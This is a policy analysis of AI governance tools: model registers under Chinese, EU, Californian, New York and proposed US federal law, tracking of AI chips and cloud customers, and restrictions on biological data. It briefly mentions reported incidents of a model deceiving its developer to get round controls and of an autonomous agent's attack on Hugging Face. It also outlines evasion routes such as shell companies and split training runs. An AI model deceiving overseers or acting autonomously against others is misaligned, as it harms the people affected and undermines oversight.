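| China's rules on algorithms (2022) and generative services (2023) | Offering a public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | The provider's name, the area of use and a self-assessment, plus a security assessment for generative services | Warnings, fines or suspension | Yes, of algorithms and services |
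| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No, a disclosure duty |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Thresholds like California's, after amendment | Similar disclosures, incident reports within 72 hours, and a statement of identity and ownership | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Disclosure duty with a simple register of large developers |

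Executive Order 14110 called for the earliest notice because it covered planned training as well as finished models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the next six months, but President Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the proposal. According to McKernon and colleagues, no existing model had reached the general threshold by September 2024, so the order provides little evidence of how well such reporting works.

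The EU's two-week notification period starts when a model meets the condition or its developer learns that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, many should have to notify before training ends. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The Commission must publish a list of the models that do pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The EU has a separate register for high-risk uses of AI, such as in policing or education, which works mainly as a contact directory.

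The Chinese government designed its register mainly to manage AI's influence on public opinion. The register classifies services by how they can affect an audience, so a company need not register a powerful model that it uses only internally. The 2022 rules require providers to file within ten working days after a service starts. However, providers of public chatbots generally wait for the regulator's approval before launching, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

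California's law requires companies to publish information, and officials can read a developer's safety framework and receive its incident reports. But the law does not create a register of models that officials could consult when an unfamiliar one causes trouble. New York's amended law comes closer to a register by requiring large developers to keep a statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

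### The federal bills of 2026

After Executive Order 14110 was revoked, the United States had no federal register of advanced models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 dealt instead with government review of some models before release. Members of Congress proposed several broader schemes that summer.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closest to a register. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. It developed from their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that also covered matters such as workforce training and international standards, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would receive registrations and incident reports. The incidents include theft of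 model weights, loss of control over a model, and, outside planned tests, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls.

The bill's duties increase with the developer's size. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which officials could adjust. Large developers would have to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting weights and deciding on releases, and the very largest would also have to hire outside auditors. The government would license these auditors rather than the developers. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

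*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines AI development spending, which includes training, later modification, security and evaluation, however a company's accounts label them. Spending helps identify important developers because it does not necessarily fall when training becomes more efficient. But the bill's definition of a frontier developer also depends on the compute threshold, so a rich company that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations might not be covered until officials lowered the threshold.

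*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and would let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions. A power to block releases would make the scheme work like a licence for some models.

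Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call reports that the Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, in an emergency, order a company to shut down or limit a model that was already running. A company without a working off-switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order would face up to $20 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies and models the law covers. To do so, it would need much of the information that a register collects.

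The bills made little progress that summer and autumn. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. But by early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote on a bill would have to wait until after the November election. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

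One obstacle is disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state rules by setting a single national standard. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the sponsors list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the act would displace. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

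### Developers who do not file

Without another way to check a register, officials learn only what developers choose to file. For the largest models, they can check it against the records of the companies that supply the chips, buildings and electricity. There are also few developers to watch. Representative Scott Franklin says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act covers only a "handful of companies". Registers of chips and cloud customers would make the checks even easier.

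Small specialised models are harder to detect. Running at 40% of their top speed, 100 H100s take about 29 days to perform 10²³ operations, the threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. A university laboratory or a start-up can rent that many chips without attracting attention. A low threshold for biology is sensible given the danger, but a regulator that sets one will depend much more on developers' honesty or on other checks, such as monitoring who obtains sensitive biological data.

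Employees can expose a company that fails to file or files false information. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a confidential incident report. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee who submitted a report could still lose their job. Restoring those protections would be an easy way to make the filings more reliable.

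Supporters also say that a government can use a register to find out whom to call in an emergency, which is true once officials know which model is responsible. When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it described an autonomous agent, which turned out to be OpenAI's. Officials could have found a telephone number for OpenAI in a register, but not whose agent it was. Tracing an agent to its developer requires some link between the agent's activity and the register entry, such as an identifier the agent carries or records from the services it uses.

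### Secrets in one place

McKernon and colleagues think some information in a register could be dangerous if made public, such as the location of computing hardware, the names of people with access to a model, and test results that could help someone misuse it. Governments cannot guarantee that they will keep this information safe. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

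Short filings would leave spies less to steal from the register. A regulator deciding which models to test needs to know whether training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but probably not the exact figure, so developers could report a range. They could keep the names of staff with access to the weights at the company, where inspectors can see them when they have a reason to. They could also keep detailed test results there and put a summary in the register. However, officials would then get the details more slowly in an emergency.

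The government could let outsiders check on the officials by publishing a few more facts, such as how many models the register holds and how often officials ask follow-up questions. Neither reveals how to build or misuse a model.

### From registration to permission

Critics fear, with some reason, that a register will grow into a licensing system. McKernon and colleagues say their register could support later measures including licences, mandatory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development, though they deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. China made the change from registration to licensing within a couple of years, moving from filing after launch to approval before it.

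Some people would welcome a register that led to stronger measures. ARI and its allies argue in their letter that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and they ask for mandatory independent audits. Anyone who shares that view would see little use in a register that could never lead to such measures.

Refusing to register models does not protect developers from government intervention either. The US had neither a register nor a licensing law for AI models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

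Legislators who want a register without a licence can limit the authority's powers in the law. A filing could take effect as soon as the authority receives it, and the authority could have no power to reject a complete one. Any suspension could require a specific danger and a court hearing. The hearing would have to come within days or weeks, because developers replace their models so quickly that a company that won its case a year later might find its model was obsolete.

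## Tracking chips and identifying cloud customers

A developer that trains a large model without registering still needs to buy chips or rent time on them from a cloud company, and the seller or cloud company could report the transaction. Governments already license many international sales of advanced chips, but they know much less about where the chips go afterwards and who uses them.

### From the factory to the data centre

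An Nvidia H100 bound for a data centre in Malaysia starts at TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chip for Nvidia. A server maker then builds it and several other H100s into a server. The server maker or a distributor sells the server to a data-centre operator, who uses it or rents it out and may sell it second-hand a few years later. Officials could track the chip or lose track of it at each of these stages.

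| Stage | What someone could record or check | How officials can lose track |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | The chip's serial number and designer | The designer conceals its real client |
| Sale | The buyer and each change of owner | A shell company places the order |
| Shipping | The export licence, waybill and customs entry | The shipper relabels the goods or sends them on to another country |
| Data centre | The chip's location | The operator moves the chip or hides some machines from inspectors |
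| Rental | The customer's identity and hours of use | The customer uses an intermediary or splits the work |
| Resale | The new owner | Nobody reports the sale |

The American export rule for AI chips covers the H100 because its total processing performance is about 15,800 (989 × 16), more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Since October 2023, the rule has also used performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that measure, a manufacturer could replace one controlled chip with several small ones that each fell below the limit.

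Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers under these rules. It scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls starts, and its density is also slightly too low to trigger them. The Commerce Department nevertheless imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and lifted it that July.

Several proposals would use a register to fill the gaps between stages. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes one that would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. Fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023, so recording each chip at manufacture would be fairly easy. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on sales and shipping. It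 proposes that the government certify distributors, require exporters to use approved shippers, and replace paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge.

But if a shell company buys the Malaysian machine and sends it to China, the register will still say Malaysia until someone checks.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Estimates of smuggling have risen quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), another Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated the total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, but the share could be anywhere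 from 1% to 40%.

The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from a few reported deals. In one, a smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Sellers told journalists they bought through overseas shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. CNAS researchers also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered these data unreliable.

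Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025. It puts the total at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips in computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. Adding up known cases of diversion and allowing for undetected ones gave about 530,000, while multiplying the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales gave about 700,000. The similar results lend the estimate some support, although both calculations include some of the same reported deals.

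The main unknown is the share of chip smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be a million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors charged several people at the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers that went to an intermediary. The prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China, but they specifically identify only $510 million worth that did. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed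 denies wrongdoing, and the missing chips have not necessarily gone to China.

Prosecutors have also pursued smaller cases. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers chips equivalent to 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. Singapore has charged three people in a fraud case involving $390 million of servers.

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were taking its chips to China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly reversed that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying that Nvidia followed export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. His admission makes it hard to dispute that smuggling happens, but it does not show which of the estimates is most accurate.

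The hearing also covered a case in which inspections produced a useful warning, but only after the customer, Megaspeed, had bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after visits to Megaspeed's data centres left the impression that the company did not want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes.

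The government has few inspectors of its own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had about $55 million a year to enforce them. CNAS estimated that smugglers made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

### Checking a chip's location by signal

Location verification would let a chip's owner show where the chip is without an in-person inspection. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

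The reply cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server and could not pass as a chip in Malaysia by answering within 10.

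Real connections are slower because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. A quick reply can therefore rule out China, but a slow one may just be due to a busy network.

The method needs more precision near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply arrived within about a millisecond. Replies to several servers in different places can narrow the location further. Ansari cites an analysis by Brass and Aarne estimating that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already contains security hardware that could hold the key.

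A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but then it would stop responding. If every legitimate owner's chips had to respond regularly, officials would learn which chips had disappeared and who had bought them, though not where the chips were. A more capable smuggler might extract the secret key and put it in a computer in Singapore, which could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. But the smuggler would have to break into each chip's security hardware separately, unless all the chips shared a flaw.

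The technology seems closer to ready than the industry has publicly suggested. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could do this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but at the December hearing Huang said the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps locate chips and detect smuggling.

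### The chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips that companies export or transfer abroad (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Timed signals are one option, but the department could choose periodic audits instead. According to Newsroom America, written statements from companies could also be enough.

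The choice matters because a shell company that lies on an order form can also lie in a written statement. Rehman objects that the bill does not require the audits to be unannounced. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow or move machines beforehand. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long given how quickly AI is advancing, and notes that the May 2025 version of the bill set shorter deadlines.

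Supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). By 8 December, the House text contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block some chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Match Act deals with chipmaking machines. Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

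### What chips could measure or enforce

Some proposals would have chips record their activity or block certain operations. Ansari reviewed 20 possible mechanisms for governing computing hardware and rated how close each is to being usable. The table gives examples from each level of readiness, and some mechanisms have versions at more than one level.

| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
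| Works now | Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, customs data, physical inspections | Electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registers, customer identification | Owners and customers can hide behind intermediaries |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, off-switches | Chips must resist owners who can take them apart |
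| Speculative | Training that can start only when several parties approve it cryptographically | No prototype exists |

Counting operations on the chip would let a regulator check a developer's reported training compute. In one design, small security circuits hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless a regulator renews it. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Space on the chip is therefore not the main obstacle, although Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

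The H100 already counts operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and software can access them. One estimate is that a secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. On that timetable, a programme that began in 2027 would not cover most chips until the early or middle 2030s.

The protection a chip needs depends on who is trying to defeat it. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly try to alter the chip's software or disguise its work, and existing techniques such as signed software can make this difficult. A well-funded smuggling network could buy equipment that extracts keys by measuring a chip's power use, or that disrupts its checks with sudden changes in voltage. A government laboratory could edit the circuits themselves, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical.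 Ansari thinks the greater danger from governments is that they could secretly insert a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip made that way.

Ansari therefore recommends that treaty inspectors aim for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, rather than chips that nobody can alter. This is a reasonable goal if inspectors can examine the chips, as they could under a treaty. Evidence of tampering is much less useful for smuggled chips, because American inspectors will not see them again.

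Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that a law requiring on-chip controls forces manufacturers to build in a vulnerability, or backdoor. If the control is an off-switch, anyone who holds or steals its key can stop the hospitals, banks and laboratories that depend on the chips. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the American government not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

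Supporters of location checks reply that the rules can exclude consumer chips and verify only location. This answers most of the objection. Signing a random number for a location check does not reveal the owner's data or let anyone turn the chip off, and chips already contain much of the necessary hardware for other purposes. But lawmakers would have to exclude consumer chips explicitly, because some exceed the performance limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800.

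It is harder to decide what should happen when a chip stops responding to location checks. If the only consequence is an investigation, a smuggled chip keeps working. Some proposals would therefore disable chips that cannot prove their location, which again raises Ball's objection to an off-switch. A law could instead prohibit remote disabling and stop new sales to buyers whose chips stop responding. This would not recover any chips, but it would make it harder for smugglers to reuse a front company.

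### What a cloud provider can see

Even perfect tracking of chips would not reveal who uses them, because a company in Beijing can rent chips located in Malaysia. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, much as banks identify theirs, by collecting details such as names, addresses and sources of payment. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on Executive Order 14110, which was revoked before the department issued a final rule.

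Cloud providers already record, for billing and maintenance, which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they consume. These records give a rough upper limit on the size of a training run. Ansari describes programs that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work.

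The records do not show what the model is learning. A provider would normally have to inspect the customer's code or data to distinguish a model for designing medicines from one for designing toxins, and many customers rent computing only on the condition that the provider does not inspect either. Customer identification is therefore more useful for enforcing rules about who may use chips than rules about what they may use them for.

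Customers can also split a large training run by training a model for a while with one provider, saving the weights, and continuing with another, so that each provider sees only a small run. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a customer could theoretically have split into 58 runs of 10²² each. Splitting gets harder as models grow, because a customer would need a thousand runs of 10²³ operations to hide one of 10²⁶.

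Running the pieces of a split training run one after another is slow, so a developer in a hurry would use several sites at once, which then have to exchange updates to the model's weights. New training methods need much less communication between sites. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though leading models are far larger. Cloud providers could detect split runs by comparing records, but they would have to share confidential customer information with competitors or a government.

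Using a front company is simpler than splitting the work. The provider checks the name and address of a real business, which then passes the computing on to someone else. Rules can require providers to find out who ultimately owns a customer, but a front company may be linked to the user only by a contract, not by ownership. Intermediaries can also be legal. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally use American chips in other countries, subject to sanctions and some limits on end use. The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba.

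### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department restricted this kind of access with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies or to companies based in Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

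Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 points of total processing performance. An H100 has 15,800 points, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for research and many smaller models, but it could not train a leading model at one site in a reasonable time.

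The rule also accounts for customers who split their work by adding together the computing in "linked data centres", which share resources and operate as a unit. A developer could still rent from several unconnected sites and combine the results occasionally, as in the training of INTELLECT-1. Whether these sites would count as linked is likely to become an important legal question.

Suppliers need a licence only if they know about the prohibited use. Under American export law, a supplier who is aware that such use is highly probable counts as knowing, so it cannot ignore obvious warning signs. A convincing front company might still pass the checks. The rule therefore also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement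 if the supplier files reports.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commerce may restrict future exports to those that continue without one. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats matter because most of the data centres are outside the United States, where BIS cannot inspect them without local cooperation.

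Early evidence suggests that Chinese developers depend heavily on overseas computing. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but a source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

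These are forecasts from the first week of the rule, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, which the threshold does not impose. Later release dates will be better evidence but still hard to interpret. Z.AI's model was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

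## Restricting training data and research results

Nobody can recall data, algorithms or research papers once they are public, so controls have to work before publication, when it is often unclear how anyone will use the material. The most detailed proposals for restricting data come from biology. The main precedents for restricting research results are American attempts to control nuclear secrets and encryption.

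### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access | Examples of safeguards |
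|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | A managed account | Access logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
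| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use | Work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance | A secure environment with stricter identity checks |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records. For AI, the environment would also need enough chips to train models, and no one could remove the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. This would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories can use.

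An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover only new data and apply to companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. The deadline is meant to avoid delays like those at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data.

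More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI, but not these particular levels. The levels are based on the assumption that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely related to it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If future models can learn more from ordinary data, the levels will need revision.

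Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. A University of Virginia researcher asks in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) whether the scheme would have restricted much of the early research data on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exemption helps once officials recognise the outbreak, but the first weeks matter most, and scientists may also need restricted data on related viruses. The exemption should probably take effect automatically and cover the pathogen's close relatives.

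American policy is also moving towards wider access. The White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would create a single point of entry to biological data, especially data that the federal government manages or funds. Wider access is compatible with restrictions if most data stays at BDL-0, and a single entry point would be a convenient place to check people who want to use the rest.

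### Managed access to biological design tools

A model trained on sensitive data can be as sensitive as the data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paper by Carter and Butchello (2026), therefore proposes limits on who can use biological design tools. These are specialised models that make biological predictions or designs, such as the shape of a protein. At most risk levels, the framework lets more people use a hosted tool than download it.

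| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

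A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1. Level 4 might include a model trained on data from high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory experiments.

Hosting is especially useful for these tools because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. The host can refuse requests or investigate unusual use. Hosting also helps honest scientists who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves. Google DeepMind already hosts AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, for anyone to use, and lets academic and other noncommercial users download the weights.

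Carter and Butchello base their identity checks on the customer screening already done by companies that make DNA to order. Users would have to show an institutional affiliation at level 2, a link to the scientific community at level 3 and a project plan at level 4. Scientists without a well-known employer could find this difficult, so Carter and Butchello call for criteria that these scientists can also meet.

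Little of this system existed by mid-2026. A month after publishing the framework, NTI still had to define the risk levels clearly and build a platform to demonstrate them. That July, *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, noted that nobody had systematically deployed checks on institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity.

### What removing data achieves

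Developers can also leave sensitive material out of training, which requires no identity checks. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's test on its own set of real software flaws, the released model exploited 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, exploited 33.3%.

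Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. K3.1 Pro may also have inherited knowledge from K3's original data, since it was built by training K3 further. An attacker who wanted a stronger free model could also have used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

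Removal seems to work better for specialised knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters on the same general mix of text, with and without documents on dual-use biology. A program flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of warning terms. In some versions, a small AI model then checked whether the flagged documents were sensitive. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents, and the two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

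The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. Even so, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train each model. The filtered models could still use sensitive information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

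Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the method on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald also co-wrote the data-level proposal. The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

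On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, but filtering reduced this gain by nearly two-thirds, to 0.071. On other proteins, the gain was almost the same without filtering (0.232) as with it (0.231).

But further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the missing ability, for less than $80 of rented computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but a thousand times as much would still be under $80,000. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, because most of the relevant protein data is already public. The tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and the team trained each model only once.

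These results strengthen the case for controlling data as well as filtering it. Removing data on only some families of viruses made the models worse mainly on those families, which suggests that narrow restrictions could leave other abilities largely intact. However, the Biosecurity Data Levels would leave existing data public, so they could not have prevented the $80 repair. They would help most with abilities that depend on new laboratory measurements, which cost far more than $80 to reproduce.

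### Staged release and review before publication

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduates of Brown University had already published their own version in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

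The staged release thus delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. During that time, OpenAI gave several universities early access to study how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it. Nobody can say how much harm the delay prevented, since little misuse followed the full release either.

A similar delay could be more useful for a biological model with a measurable dangerous ability. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for evaluating such models before release, including what they might be able to do after learning from additional data. A test of the filtered model alone would have missed what a user could easily restore with the $80 repair.

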